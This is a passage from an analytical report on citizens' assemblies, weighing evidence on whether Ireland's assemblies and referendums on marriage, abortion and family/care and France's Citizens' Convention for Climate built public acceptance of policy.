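The Irish figures lead to a very different conclusion. Ignoring an assembly there caused no measurable loss, so *l* is zero and any chance that the government will follow the advice makes the assembly worthwhile, apart from what it costs to run. But Germann and colleagues point out that the public might turn against assemblies if governments repeatedly overruled them, which nobody has tested.

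Van Dijk and Lefevere cite OECD figures for 55 mini-publics, in which authorities carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. Partial adoption in Flanders lowered measures of political support by 0.15 to 0.32 points. If acceptance fell by the low end of that range, the expected change is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.53, a gain of about 0.05 points. At the high end, it is a loss of about 0.03. Either way, the average assembly would barely change public acceptance. This calculation treats ignoring five proposals out of fifty like ignoring one out of two, which probably overstates the loss from partial adoption.

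These calculations also leave out publicity. Publicity doesn't affect the break-even chance if equal shares of the public would hear about an honoured assembly and an ignored one, but the shares may well differ. To illustrate with invented figures, if 30% would hear that the government had followed the advice and 60% that it had ignored it, perhaps because the members complained on television, the break-even chance for acceptance rises from 54% to 70%. If the shares were 40% and 10% instead, it would fall to 23%. A government that expects to drop most of the recommendations therefore has good reason to do so quietly, and members who keep pressing for a reply make that harder.

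## Ireland: marriage, abortion and the referendums that failed

The Irish constitution dates from 1937, contains detailed clauses on social policy, and can be changed only by referendum. If an Irish assembly recommends a constitutional change and the government takes it up, the public votes on it after a campaign in which opponents can argue against it. This provides some of the evidence that survey experiments lack.

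The table gives the results that matter most here. It leaves out a 2018 vote that removed a provision on blasphemy.

| Proposal | Date | Body that had considered the subject | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | May 2015 | Constitutional Convention | 62% |
| Lower the minimum age of presidential candidates | May 2015 | Constitutional Convention | 27% |
| Repeal the ban on abortion | May 2018 | Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 | 66% |
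| Widen the definition of the family | March 2024 | Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality | 32% |
| Replace a clause on mothers' duties in the home with one on care | March 2024 | Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality | 26% |

### The Convention and the marriage vote

The Constitutional Convention met from late 2012 to early 2014. It had an independent chair, 66 citizens chosen by lottery and 33 politicians, so only two thirds of its members formed a mini-public. Of the politicians, 29 came from the Irish parliament and four from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The convention's eight topics included the voting age, the electoral system and same-sex marriage.

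Marriage went to the Convention because the governing parties disagreed about it. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the Labour Party had promised marriage equality in its 2011 manifesto, but its larger coalition partner, the centre-right Fine Gael, was lukewarm. Over a weekend in April 2013, the members heard from experts, a Catholic bishop, the grown-up children of same-sex couples and a gay man who opposed the change. They then voted 79% in favour of recommending marriage equality.

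Enda Kenny, the Taoiseach (prime minister) and leader of Fine Gael, was a social conservative who had refused to say what he thought of same-sex marriage. He endorsed the recommendation fairly quickly, although his government's programme didn't commit him to a referendum. On 22 May 2015, 62% of voters approved the change. Turnout was 60.5%, the highest for an Irish referendum in 20 years.

### The abortion assembly

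In 1983 two thirds of voters backed the Eighth Amendment, which put a ban on abortion into the constitution. Nine years later, in a case about a pregnant 14-year-old who had been raped, the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment allowed an abortion if the woman's life was at risk, including from suicide. In 1992 and 2002, voters rejected government proposals to rule out suicide as a ground. Most politicians then avoided the subject until 2012, when a pregnant woman, Savita Halappanavar, died in circumstances that suggested the amendment had affected her doctors' decisions. A law passed in 2013 split Fine Gael even though it was very limited.

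At the 2016 election, Labour promised a referendum on repeal, while Fine Gael promised a citizens' assembly. Fine Gael then led a minority government, and at least one independent member of parliament made a repeal referendum a condition of joining it. So politicians with bargaining power were demanding a referendum before any assembly had met.

The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18, which had no politicians among its members, recommended repeal and suggested allowing abortion for any reason up to the twelfth week of pregnancy. Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020) report in *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* that many people were sceptical and asked how representative the members were. An all-party parliamentary committee then examined the report and broadly agreed with it. Cunningham, O'Malley and Quinlan (2025) note in *Campaigns, Mobilisation, and Composition Effects in the 2018 Irish Abortion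 Referendum* that even some avowedly pro-life members of parliament supported it. The two main centre-right parties gave their members a free vote, and the bill for a referendum passed by 110 votes to 32. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters backed repeal.

*The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, an essay on a constitutional-law blog, points out how close this was to the 64% of assembly members who had voted for abortion without restriction. The match is less impressive than it looks, because members were voting on how freely abortion should be available, while the public was voting on whether to repeal the ban. In an exit poll, only 52% of voters agreed with abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

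### What the public already thought

Irish surveys have long asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0, for a total ban on abortion, to 10, for making it freely available to any woman who wants one. Cunningham and his co-authors collect the results, in per cent:

| Year | Near a total ban (0–2) | In between (3–7) | Near free availability (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 33.5 | 38.2 | 23.4 |
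| 2007 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 26.7 |
| 2011 | 15 | 50 | 27 |
| 2016 | 15 | 44 | 35 |
| 2018 | 18 | 41 | 40 |

Support for a total ban collapsed mostly before 2011, years before the assembly. The average position on abortion was 6.07 after the 2016 election and 6.10 on the day of the referendum. If the assembly or the campaign had changed many people's minds, that average should have risen.

The figures come from separate polls of voters in two different ballots, and the 2018 question was worded slightly differently, so small shifts mean little. They also don't measure how people would have voted on repeal. If everyone at the liberal end voted Yes in 2018 and everyone at the other end voted No, about two thirds of the people in between must have voted Yes to produce the result. Nobody knows how that group would have voted in 2016. The assembly could have reassured some of them without changing their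 position on the scale.

Voting on abortion changed greatly over 35 years. *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018) reports that 38% of men and 25% of women voted against the ban in 1983, while 66% of men and 72% of women voted to repeal it in 2018. Weekly church attendance fell from 90% in 1973 to 30% in the 2018 exit poll. In that poll, Elkink and colleagues found that 83% of people who went to church less than weekly voted Yes, compared with 38% of those who went every week. Among voters under 25, 87% voted Yes, compared with 30% of those over 75. A chapter by Reidy, one of the co-authors, *The 2018 abortion referendum: over before it began!*, describes how conflict over contraception, divorce and abortion had divided the country for decades.

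There is less evidence on marriage from before the Convention because the main study's surveys date from 2015. However, the study does compare age groups with those in a 1992 vote on the right to travel abroad for an abortion and to get information about it. People who had been 18 to 24 in 1992 voted on marriage much like others who were in their forties by 2015, while generations that had joined the electorate since 1992 were far more liberal. This suggests that much of the change came from younger voters replacing older ones.

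In 2019 voters also approved easier divorce by a large majority, though no assembly had considered the question. Socially liberal proposals could evidently pass in referendums without one.

### Campaigns and personal stories

Another explanation is the campaigning. In 2018 the umbrella group for repeal, Together for Yes, knew from private polling that undecided voters disliked talk of rights and choice but worried about women's health, rape and fatal foetal abnormalities. It adopted the slogan "Care, Compassion and Change" and trained women and families to tell their own stories in the media. In the later television debates, women in the audience probably connected with viewers better than the campaign leaders on stage did. Opponents of repeal had to defend the law in the hardest cases, which Cunningham and colleagues think put off some of the law's supporters.

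One politician who called himself pro-life said before the vote that he still held his beliefs but no longer thought he had "the right to enforce them onto others". He attributed this change to the stories of hardship he had heard, and didn't mention the assembly.

Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the campaign changed the size of the majority by affecting who voted, but didn't change the outcome. They estimate that turnout among women rose from 66% at the 2016 election to almost 80%, while men's fell from 78% to about 65%. Those changes look too large. The estimates depend on the share of women in the exit poll, which was 56%. An exit survey in 2024 also had 56% women, so women may just be more willing to answer questions outside a polling station. However, turnout in 2018 was also higher in constituencies with more women, which gives the estimates some independent support.

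The marriage campaign seems to have worked in a similar way. About a quarter of people in the 2015 survey had met canvassers at the door. People visited by the Yes side were more likely to vote, but no more likely to vote Yes.

All the parties in parliament supported same-sex marriage, and the leaders of the main parties supported repeal. Party backing may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the assemblies, because the assemblies are supposed to have persuaded the parties.

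### Whether knowing about the assembly predicted votes

If voters treat an assembly as a trusted proxy, those who know about it should be more likely to follow its advice. In the week after the marriage referendum, Elkink and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adults and asked whether four statements about the Convention were true. For example, 77% knew that it had recommended the referendum, and 56% knew that ordinary citizens had taken part. People with more correct answers were no more likely to have voted, but they were more likely to have voted Yes, even after the researchers allowed for age, class, social attitudes and knowledge of what the referendum would change.

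This may only show that well-informed people voted Yes. The researchers reply that knowing about the Convention was almost unrelated to knowing the referendum's consequences. But their questions about consequences covered disputed campaign claims, such as whether priests would have to marry same-sex couples. Someone could follow politics closely enough to know about the Convention and still not score well on those questions.

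The 2018 exit poll covered 3,779 voters, and the analysis that included the assembly used 771 of them. Each extra correct answer to three questions about the assembly multiplied the odds of a Yes vote by about 1.4. That would raise an evenly torn voter's chance of voting Yes from 50% to 59%, but would raise a 95% chance only to 96%. Religion, age and above all opinions on abortion predicted the vote very accurately, so most voters were already close to certain one way or the other.

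One of the three questions is also flawed. It asked voters to judge the false claim that only supporters of repeal had sat in the assembly. Opponents of repeal who suspected the assembly was rigged would be more likely to get this wrong, so the score partly measures hostility to the assembly as well as ignorance of it. The researchers controlled for opinions on abortion and trust in the assembly, which should remove some of the problem, but they had no measure of the same respondents' general political knowledge.

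Trust made no detectable difference to how people voted. This is some evidence against the trusted-proxy theory, and it matches Már and Gastil's finding that American voters used panels' advice largely regardless of whether they trusted it. The analysis could have missed an effect of trust if trust had first changed people's opinions on abortion, but average opinion was stable between 2016 and 2018, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

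An assembly might also help voters to choose according to their values. Suiter and Reidy (2019), in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates*, found in three Irish referendums that people's votes matched their core values more closely when an assembly had considered the issue beforehand. However, a clear, heavily publicised question about marriage or abortion probably also makes it easier for people to vote this way. Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, claims that the information and debate the assemblies brought also affected turnout. But knowledge of the Convention didn't predict turnout in 2015, and the 2018 poll covered only people who had voted.

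### Two defeats for assemblies' subjects

On the day they approved same-sex marriage, voters also rejected a lower age limit for presidential candidates, another change the Convention had recommended. The No vote was 73.1%, then the highest in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*). At most 27% of voters can have voted Yes to both, as the Convention recommended, and many of them presumably liked both ideas anyway. The Convention's recommendation wasn't enough to pass the age change, which few people had asked for. However, it got far less attention than the marriage recommendation, and people might have followed it if they had known about it.

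The defeats in March 2024 followed the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which met in 2020–21. Its members wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's amendment covered only care within families, which the state would "strive to support". A separate amendment would have extended the constitutional definition of the family to "other durable relationships", which the government didn't define. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, notes in its account of the defeats that the government departed from the wording of both the assembly and a parliamentary committee, and left only about six weeks to explain the amendments.

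Polls in the month before the vote had shown both amendments ahead, but 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, said the government had gone on a "solo run" and that she would hold the votes again with the assembly's wording (eolas Magazine).

Better wording might have changed the result of the family referendum. The *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025), commissioned by Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, is based on interviews with 3,557 people leaving polling stations. Of those who voted No in the family referendum, 27% said the wording was poor or vague and 5% specifically named "durable relationships". If nobody gave both reasons and a better text had won over all these voters, the Yes vote would have risen from 32% to 54%.

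The care amendment would have been harder to pass. About 12% of No voters objected to its wording, and another 20% feared that it would weaken the state's duties or harm carers or disabled people. Winning over all of them would have raised the Yes vote to just under 50%. Both calculations are generous, since people who object to a proposal's wording often dislike the proposal too. No voters were also more likely to refuse the interview, and those who refused may have had other reasons for voting No.

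The survey also found that 47% of voters knew there had been an assembly on gender equality. The share was 57% among people who voted Yes on the family amendment and 41% among those who voted No. Applied to the actual result, these shares imply that roughly 40% of voters who knew about the assembly backed the amendment, against 26% of those who didn't. For the care amendment, the figures are about 34% and 20%. Knowledge of an assembly therefore predicted Yes votes in 2024, as it had in the earlier studies. But even if that knowledge caused the whole difference, both amendments would still have lost had every voter known.

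### Other reasons for the 2024 result

The survey suggests that the No votes were partly due to confusion. A quarter of No voters on care said they lacked clarity or information, and 16% of No voters on the family cited a lack of information. Another 17% on the family and 16% on care saw no need for change. Leo Varadkar, Taoiseach at the time, admitted afterwards that the government had struggled to convince people the referendums were necessary. Opponents suggested that the family amendment might affect immigration and farmers' taxes, according to The Irish Times (2024), although the government's legal adviser thought an effect on immigration unlikely.

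*Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) offers the more general explanation that the constitution blocked a specific reform in 2015 and 2018, whereas the 2024 amendments were abstract statements of values. This is persuasive for abortion but less so for marriage, because lawyers disagreed about whether that change needed a referendum, and the government held one partly out of caution. Still, voters in 2015 could see exactly who would be able to marry if the amendment passed.

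The political scientist Michael Gallagher thinks that an assembly may have made things worse. In *Post referendum reflections*, Gallagher (2024) suggests that without one, a government might have proposed only deleting the reference to mothers' duties in the home, with a strong chance of success. Nobody can test that directly, but it identifies a weakness in the "better proposal" route to consent, since a body that hears from many affected groups may produce a broader proposal with more for opponents to attack.

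Gallagher also asks whether assemblies should avoid questions about how to allocate resources. He argues that on almost any area of policy, members are likely to conclude that the government should spend more, while a government has to weigh that spending against other uses of the money. Organisers could give members a fixed budget, but their conclusions would then depend heavily on who set it.

### Persuading voters or giving politicians cover

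The Irish record supports the political-cover theory better than the trusted-proxy theory. The clearest evidence is that Kenny endorsed the Convention's recommendation in 2013, even though he had avoided the issue, his government hadn't promised a vote and he could easily have let it drop. The Journal, an Irish news site, notes that almost every Irish referendum can be traced to a commitment in a government's programme, so the marriage vote was unusual. Elkink and colleagues add that opposition parties had little reason to obstruct the Convention's proposal, because politicians from every party had sat in the Convention.

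For abortion, Cunningham and colleagues report a sense that the assembly had shown politicians that loosening the law would not be "political suicide". The assembly may have had even more influence over what the government proposed to do after repeal. The government proposed allowing abortion without a stated reason up to 12 weeks, which went well beyond the hard cases that the Yes campaign preferred to discuss and had the support of only a bare majority of voters. A cautious government seems unlikely to have started from that position without the assembly.

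This evidence comes mainly from the timing of events and from people close to them, so it leaves room for doubt. Opinion polls may also have influenced politicians. A 2015 commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that Fine Gael grew more enthusiastic about same-sex marriage as public support for it became clearer. In 2017 Fine Gael replaced Kenny with the younger and more liberal Varadkar, who immediately committed to an abortion referendum. Given the pressure from campaigners and the government's independent ally, that vote might well have happened without the assembly, though perhaps later and followed by a narrower law.

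The assemblies also gave ministers only limited political cover. Ministers used them to justify holding referendums, and voters made the final decision, so ministers never had to tell an unwilling public that a hundred citizens had already decided. When the government lost the 2024 referendums, the assembly didn't protect it from blame, and Sinn Féin could easily attack ministers for departing from the members' wording. The next coalition's programme didn't commit it to any constitutional change.

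The abortion referendum is nevertheless a good example of consent. Few people on the losing side challenged the result's legitimacy, even though many believed the new law would permit the killing of unborn children. Cunningham and his co-authors attribute this to the large majority and the clear sense that people had known what they were voting for. In the first Irish survey experiment, letting voters decide raised the losers' acceptance about twice as much as following an assembly did, so the referendum probably contributed more to acceptance than the assembly.

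### From moral questions to risk policy

Abortion and the nuclear waste store both involve technical evidence that most people haven't studied, medical in one case and geological in the other, and a judgement about values that the evidence can't settle. Some people feel too strongly about these issues to be bought off, and politicians would rather not be responsible for either.

A more important difference is what the public thought at the start. Irish politicians remembered the bitter campaigns of the 1980s and still feared a conservative majority that had mostly disappeared, so an assembly could reassure them by showing them what informed citizens thought. When the public resists a policy that experts favour, politicians are right to fear the voters. An assembly might still show that people accept the policy once they have studied the evidence, but the minister would face an electorate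 that hadn't studied it and could reject the policy in a referendum.

The burdens on the losing side differ too. Same-sex marriage took nothing material from the people who voted against it. Opponents of abortion thought the harm would fall on unborn children, which is a grave objection but not a material loss to the opponents themselves. The waste store would burden one region, which the rest of the country could easily outvote. A national majority as large as Ireland's in 2018 would therefore be much weaker evidence that the losers would put up with the result.

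Abortion also suited a referendum because it could be put as a yes-or-no question. Voters could understand what it meant to repeal the ban and leave the details to parliament, but a safety policy often consists of details, such as how much risk is acceptable, who inspects the site and what residents receive in return. The care amendment is a closer comparison to safety policy than marriage is, because it raised questions about money and the state's obligations, and some people who wanted more support for carers voted against it. The assembly that dealt with abortion later considered climate change, which is closer still to risk policy, but the government didn't put the assembly's climate proposals to a referendum.

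## France: the Citizens' Convention for Climate

France is a better test than Ireland of how an assembly handles a policy that experts favour and the public has already rejected. In autumn 2018 the government was about to raise its carbon tax, which most economists consider one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. It had also cut taxes for the rich and lowered the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h. That November, protesters in yellow vests, known as the gilets jaunes, began occupying roundabouts daily and gathering every Saturday. They dominated French politics for nearly six months, and President Macron suspended the tax rise.

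People cared about the climate despite the protests. BSI Economics' *French opinions on climate policies* summarises a study based on a survey of 3,000 people in early 2019. Respondents knew little about climate change but worried about its consequences, and they were willing to live more greenly if everyone shared the effort fairly. But they overwhelmingly rejected a carbon tax, even if the state paid the revenue back to households.

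### A promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

The government first organised a "Grand National Debate", with 10,000 local meetings and 18 regional conferences of 70 to 100 randomly selected people. A group of activists, the Gilets Citoyens, wanted a full citizens' assembly on climate. Macron announced one in April 2019 and promised to send its proposals "without filter" to voters, parliament or the government. In return, he asked the members for texts ready to become law.

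Charles Girard, writing for Verfassungsblog, points out that the promise was ambiguous: it could mean that Macron would adopt the proposals as they stood, or only that proposals had to be legally sound before anyone could act on them. The prime minister's letter setting up the convention committed the government only to a public response, and under the French constitution only parliament can pass laws. When critics later accused Macron of breaking his word, he replied that a text by 150 citizens wasn't "the Bible or the Koran". Berghmans (2024), who helped study the convention, also calls its mandate ambiguous, but adds that the filtering was defensible.

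### Choosing and steering the 150

The polling company Harris Interactive recruited the members by telephone in August and September 2019. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, give the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Phone numbers generated at random | 300,000 |
| Working numbers contacted | 96,500 |
| People who picked up or answered a text message | 11,400 |
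| People interested in taking part | 4,100 |
| People selected | 191 |
| Members at the first session | 159 |

About 4% of the people contacted were interested, a typical rate for an assembly. The organisers set quotas for sex, age, education, occupation, region and type of settlement, and paid members €84 a day plus childcare and lost income. People without the baccalauréat, the school-leaving qualification, were still underrepresented, making up 41% of members compared with 50% of the population.

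The organisers set no quota for attitudes to climate change, partly because no census records them. Fabre and his co-authors found that members' views were broadly similar to the public's, but members were somewhat keener on climate policy and more trusting of other people. After less than a day at the convention, 87% of them believed that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex policy, compared with about 30% of the public. Trusting people may have been more likely to volunteer, or a pleasant first day may have made members more trusting.

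The convention met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, interrupted by a transport strike and the pandemic. It cost €6.7 million, up from a planned €4.5 million. *Getting Climate Citizens' Assemblies Right* (Mellier and Wilson, 2020), an article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives an earlier figure of €5.4 million and puts the British climate assembly's budget at about a tenth of that.

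Some of the money paid for an unusually large support staff. A governance committee set the agenda, invited most of the speakers and wrote the voting rules. Its co-chairs, Thierry Pech and Laurence Tubiana, came from think tanks, and they filled 13 more seats with people from business, unions, universities and other think tanks. Two more seats rotated among the convention's members. The committee also appointed 19 technical experts and six lawyers, who turned the members' ideas into legal text. Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention as a team of 30, knew of no other assembly with such a legal group. Three guarantors monitored the fairness of the process.

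The committee divided the members into five groups covering housing, transport, food, consumption, and production and work. Because these topics all concern how people use energy, the convention hardly discussed how to produce it. It largely avoided nuclear power, so France's largest assembly on climate offers no evidence about the country's main dispute over technological risk.

In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) criticises how the groups worked. About five members sat at each table without a facilitator, and the most talkative sometimes took over while others looked at their phones. A representative of the environment ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole convention, but a speaker from a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had only five. Speakers often agreed with each other or didn't make their differences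 clear, so members could easily miss that they had a political choice to make. Giraudet and colleagues noticed similar problems. They add that experts rarely had a chance to challenge each other's evidence, and that some of the members' requests for particular speakers were not met.

### How the carbon tax left the agenda

The governance committee planned for a special group of members to discuss the carbon tax. Early support for raising the tax was fairly high, considering the protests. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered the researchers' questionnaire (53%) favoured an increase to limit emissions. At the start of the second session, members were still willing to accept an increase if the revenue went to climate measures.

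Later in that session, economists came to explain the arguments for and against the tax. A few members angrily interrupted and said they weren't there to make up for the government's failure on the carbon tax. One cited a question from the researchers' questionnaire as proof of a hidden plan to make members endorse the tax. The researchers hadn't tested the questionnaire beforehand. When they reread it, they agreed that a few questions could seem biased, and they reworded them.

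The convention never discussed the subject again, and the special group turned to financing and the constitution instead. At the final session, members voted on whether to wait five years before discussing an increase. Of the 105 who took part, 57% were in favour and 28% against.

This is weak evidence that people turn against a carbon tax once they have studied it. The members hardly studied it, because the outburst ended the discussion soon after it began. The questions also differed, and someone could believe that France needs a higher tax and still vote for a moratorium, whether to avoid another revolt or to protect the rest of the package. The 57% was about 60 of the roughly 160 members.

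Opinion seems to have hardened, though. Fabre and colleagues could compare the answers that 28 members gave at the first session and again three months later. The number strongly opposed to a carbon tax rose from three to eight, and the number strongly in favour from one to two.

Giraudet and colleagues take the episode as a sign of the members' independence. The members did stop the organisers from steering them towards the tax. But a few people halted the discussion, although about half the members had recently supported an increase. A facilitator could have protected the speakers and let the members vote on whether to continue.

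The episode is discouraging for ministers who hope to use an assembly as political cover. The government needed a respectable way to return to a tax that economists wanted and the public had rejected, and some members objected because they suspected the government was using them to do this. An assembly convened after a revolt is especially likely to include people with that suspicion.

### 149 measures and no referendum

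At the final session in June 2020, the members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks. They rejected only the block that would have cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours, which many thought unrealistic. Lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h got 60% of the vote. Each of the other 42 blocks got at least 85%.

This agreement is weaker evidence of support for each measure than it looks, because members voted on blocks of up to 13 measures and couldn't reject one without rejecting the whole block. Suppose everyone likes nine of the measures in a block of ten, but only 40% want the tenth. If the other 60% accept it to get the other nine, the block passes unanimously and the tenth measure appears to have everyone's support. Many members complained about the procedure, which they had learned of only hours earlier.

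The division of labour also made objections less likely. Each member had helped to write only about a fifth of the measures and had to trust the other groups for the rest. Members rated their confidence in the other groups' work at 7.8 out of 10 on average.

The citizens voted without knowing whether the package would meet the 40% emissions reduction target, because the technical experts never estimated its combined effect. The experts rated the effect of each block of measures from low to high, but shared those ratings only days before the vote. They put the package's cost at about €6 billion a year. Most measures included extra benefits or exemptions for poorer households, though nobody systematically checked whether the package as a whole was fair.

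Members could also ask for a referendum on their proposals, subject to Macron's approval, and prominent organisers more or less openly encouraged this. The members chose a referendum for the crime of ecocide (serious damage to the environment) and for two changes to the constitution, but 60 to 80% voted against one for their technical measures. Some thought the public less "enlightened" than they had become, an argument close to the shortcut that Lafont warns against. They also feared that people would use the vote to punish Macron. Others dreaded having to campaign, which they hadn't agreed to do when they joined.

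Vernaillen's *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures* describes an Odoxa poll in which 81% of adults favoured a referendum on the most important proposals. According to Courant, some Convention members later regretted their vote. A referendum would have let them take their proposals to voters, bypassing the ministers who were about to rewrite them, although Macron could have refused to hold one.

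### Three vetoes and a rewritten bill

A week after the final session, Macron received the members at the Élysée Palace and accepted 146 of the 149 measures. He rejected the other three, calling his vetoes "jokers". He thought the proposed 4% tax on company dividends to pay for climate policy would harm competitiveness. He said the proposed change to the constitution's preamble would place nature above all liberties. He also rejected the motorway speed limit, saying he had made a similar mistake before.

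Ministers then rewrote the accepted proposals, consulting members at several meetings. *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies* (Galván and Zografos, 2023) concludes from interviews and documents that the members had real power during the convention but lost it while the government was drafting the law, when political and economic interests prevailed. According to the Observatoire des multinationales, which monitors large companies, industries lobbied by suggesting that binding rules were unnecessary, with carmakers promoting electric cars, airlines promoting "green airplanes", and advertisers promoting their own contribution to the climate transition.

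The government presented its climate bill in February 2021. It estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two thirds of the emissions target, but the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suspected the true figure was lower. Matthieu Orphelin, a member of parliament and former engineer at the state's environment agency, calculated that France would cut emissions by only 21.9% by 2030 instead of 40%, according to Eurasia Review's *French Climate Bill Draws Fire After Government Snubs Citizens’ Convention*. The measures he wanted to restore, including compulsory full renovation of homes and limits on advertising, all came from the convention.

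Later that month, the members met again to grade the government's follow-up. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for how far it would allow France to meet the target fairly. On the first question, about 20 of the 96 members whose grades counted gave a zero. They also gave zeros to many individual measures, even those that the convention's experts thought the government had followed closely. Giraudet and colleagues suspect that these zeros were a protest vote. Without the zeros on the first question, the average would still have been only about 4.2. The members nevertheless gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 for their potential to improve democracy.

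Deputies proposed more than 7,000 amendments before parliament passed the law in July 2021. Two weeks earlier, the government had abandoned the only referendum it was preparing, on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution. The Senate had objected that the word "guarantees" would oblige the state to achieve results.

### 3.3 out of 10, or 71% adopted

In June 2021, Courant counted 10% of the recommendations as accepted unchanged, 37% as modified or watered down, and 53% as rejected. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of them, and a further 51% in modified form. It concludes that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. The European Climate Foundation, which supports climate policy, commissioned the study.

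The government's own count was higher still. In February 2021 it said it had implemented 75 proposals and was implementing 71 others, according to a news report reposted as *Citizen's panel slams French government response to reducing emissions* (2021). The total of 146 matches the number Macron had accepted. By contrast, Giraudet (2024) puts the share effectively followed up in law by the government at 20 to 50%.

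The members' low grade and the adoption rate of 71% can both be accurate. The convention proposed banning domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The law lowered the threshold to two and a half hours, so the ban affected only a few routes. A researcher can fairly record the proposal as implemented in modified form, even though a member who wanted to ban most domestic flights would have good reason to call it a defeat.

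The counts differ partly because they covered different things at different times. The convention wanted to tax cars over 1,400 kg. Courant lists this among the bold proposals missing from the climate bill, but a separate budget law taxed cars over 1,800 kg from 2022, and parliament lowered the threshold to 1,600 kg in 2024. The proposal was therefore absent from the law the members were judging but belongs in a longer-term count of modified measures. The researchers may also have used different definitions, so the doubling from 10% to 20% doesn't necessarily mean that the government fully implemented twice as many proposals over those four years.

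The members were also judging progress towards the 40% target, and a count of recommendations doesn't reflect that some measures mattered far more for this than others. The experts thought the package would cost €6 billion a year, two thirds of which would go on four measures: renovating the worst-insulated homes, tightening fuel-efficiency standards, developing railways and restricting air travel.

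Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. The preference for incentives is consistent with the lobbying, because carmakers benefit from a subsidy for electric cars but not from a tax on heavy cars. This preference is a problem for assemblies on risk policy, which depends mainly on limits and prohibitions. The success of detailed proposals suggests the lawyers may have been worth having, although members and experts may also have put more work into ideas that already looked likely to succeed.

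Some of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention took them up, which is the study's best evidence that the convention itself had an effect.

### What the public knew and wanted

Fabre and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in April and May 2020, before the convention published its proposals, and another 1,000 that October and November. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

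| | Spring 2020 | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they knew very or fairly well what the convention was | 22 | 42 |
| Had at least heard of it | 69 | 81 |
| Described it well when asked (of those who had heard of it) | 7 | 10 |
| Were confident that randomly chosen citizens can deliberate productively | 32 | 28 |

Mellier and Wilson cite a poll from June 2020 in which 70% of people had heard of the convention. This matches the 69 to 81% who had at least heard of it, and is higher than the 22% and 42% because having heard of the convention is an easier test. They also describe a "genuine national debate" at breakfast tables and in cafés, but awareness alone is weak evidence of that. In the autumn, only 23% of those who had heard of the convention knew that it had published any measures. One respondent described it as a meeting of several countries about the climate.

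In both surveys, the measures that the convention had considered suitable for a referendum kept their majorities of more than 65%. Most people also backed the convention's other proposals in the survey, except the lower motorway speed limit. But 58% of those who had heard of the convention agreed with more negative statements about it than positive ones. Many called it a publicity exercise and expected the government to adopt only the proposals it already liked.

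Fabre and colleagues report that 49% of those who had heard of the convention thought its members unrepresentative, whereas Giraudet and colleagues give 74% from the same survey, probably because they left out people with no opinion. On another question, Fabre and colleagues report that half the public supported an assembly of 150 randomly chosen citizens with a veto over parliament, and fewer than three in ten opposed it. Without the undecided, support rises to at least 63%, and Giraudet and colleagues give 63% and 68% for the two waves. If the 74% also excludes the undecided, about a sixth of those who had heard of the convention thought its members representative, half thought they weren't, and a third didn't know.

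Most of the doubters suspected that the members included too many environmentalists or government supporters. They were partly right about the environmentalists, since members started out somewhat more supportive of climate policy than the public, but the convention otherwise resembled the country quite well. An assembly can be fairly representative without people believing that it is, and in that case it works poorly as a trusted proxy.

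### Building consent or recording support

In both surveys, Fabre and colleagues asked about six climate policies, at least three of which became part of the convention's final proposals. Between the surveys, the share of people who said they knew of the convention almost doubled, but support for all six policies fell slightly, by at most six points. If the convention had built consent, support for its measures should have risen after people heard about them.

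But these surveys can't rule out a modest effect. Awareness rose by 20 points, so if learning about the convention made someone 10 points more likely to support a measure, national support would have risen by only two points. Two samples of 1,000 can't reliably detect a change of less than about four. The spring survey also wasn't a true baseline, because the convention had already been meeting for six months. Even so, the public had said in early 2019, before Macron announced the convention, that it would change its way of life if the effort was fairly shared. The simplest explanation is that the members wrote policies that most people were already willing to support.

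Fabre and colleagues similarly treat the public's agreement as evidence that the convention represented the population correctly. That is to the members' credit, and would have been useful to a government that had misjudged the public so badly in 2018.

The carbon tax and the motorway speed limit come closest to testing whether the convention won people over to policies they had resisted, and neither shows that it did. The convention refused to discuss the tax. It narrowly endorsed the speed limit, but most of the public still opposed the limit, and Macron vetoed it.

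Some members did change their minds about unpopular ideas. Among the small group that answered the researchers' questions twice, support for building more densely in cities rose from 28% to 60% in three months. Nothing similar happened among the public. Fabre and colleagues think that better communication might have helped, but the members had little contact with the people they were meant to persuade. They made little use of the roughly 3,400 contributions that the public posted on the convention's website, because they already had more information than they could handle. From the sixth session, the governance committee also kept group discussions and drafting confidential to protect members from outside pressure.

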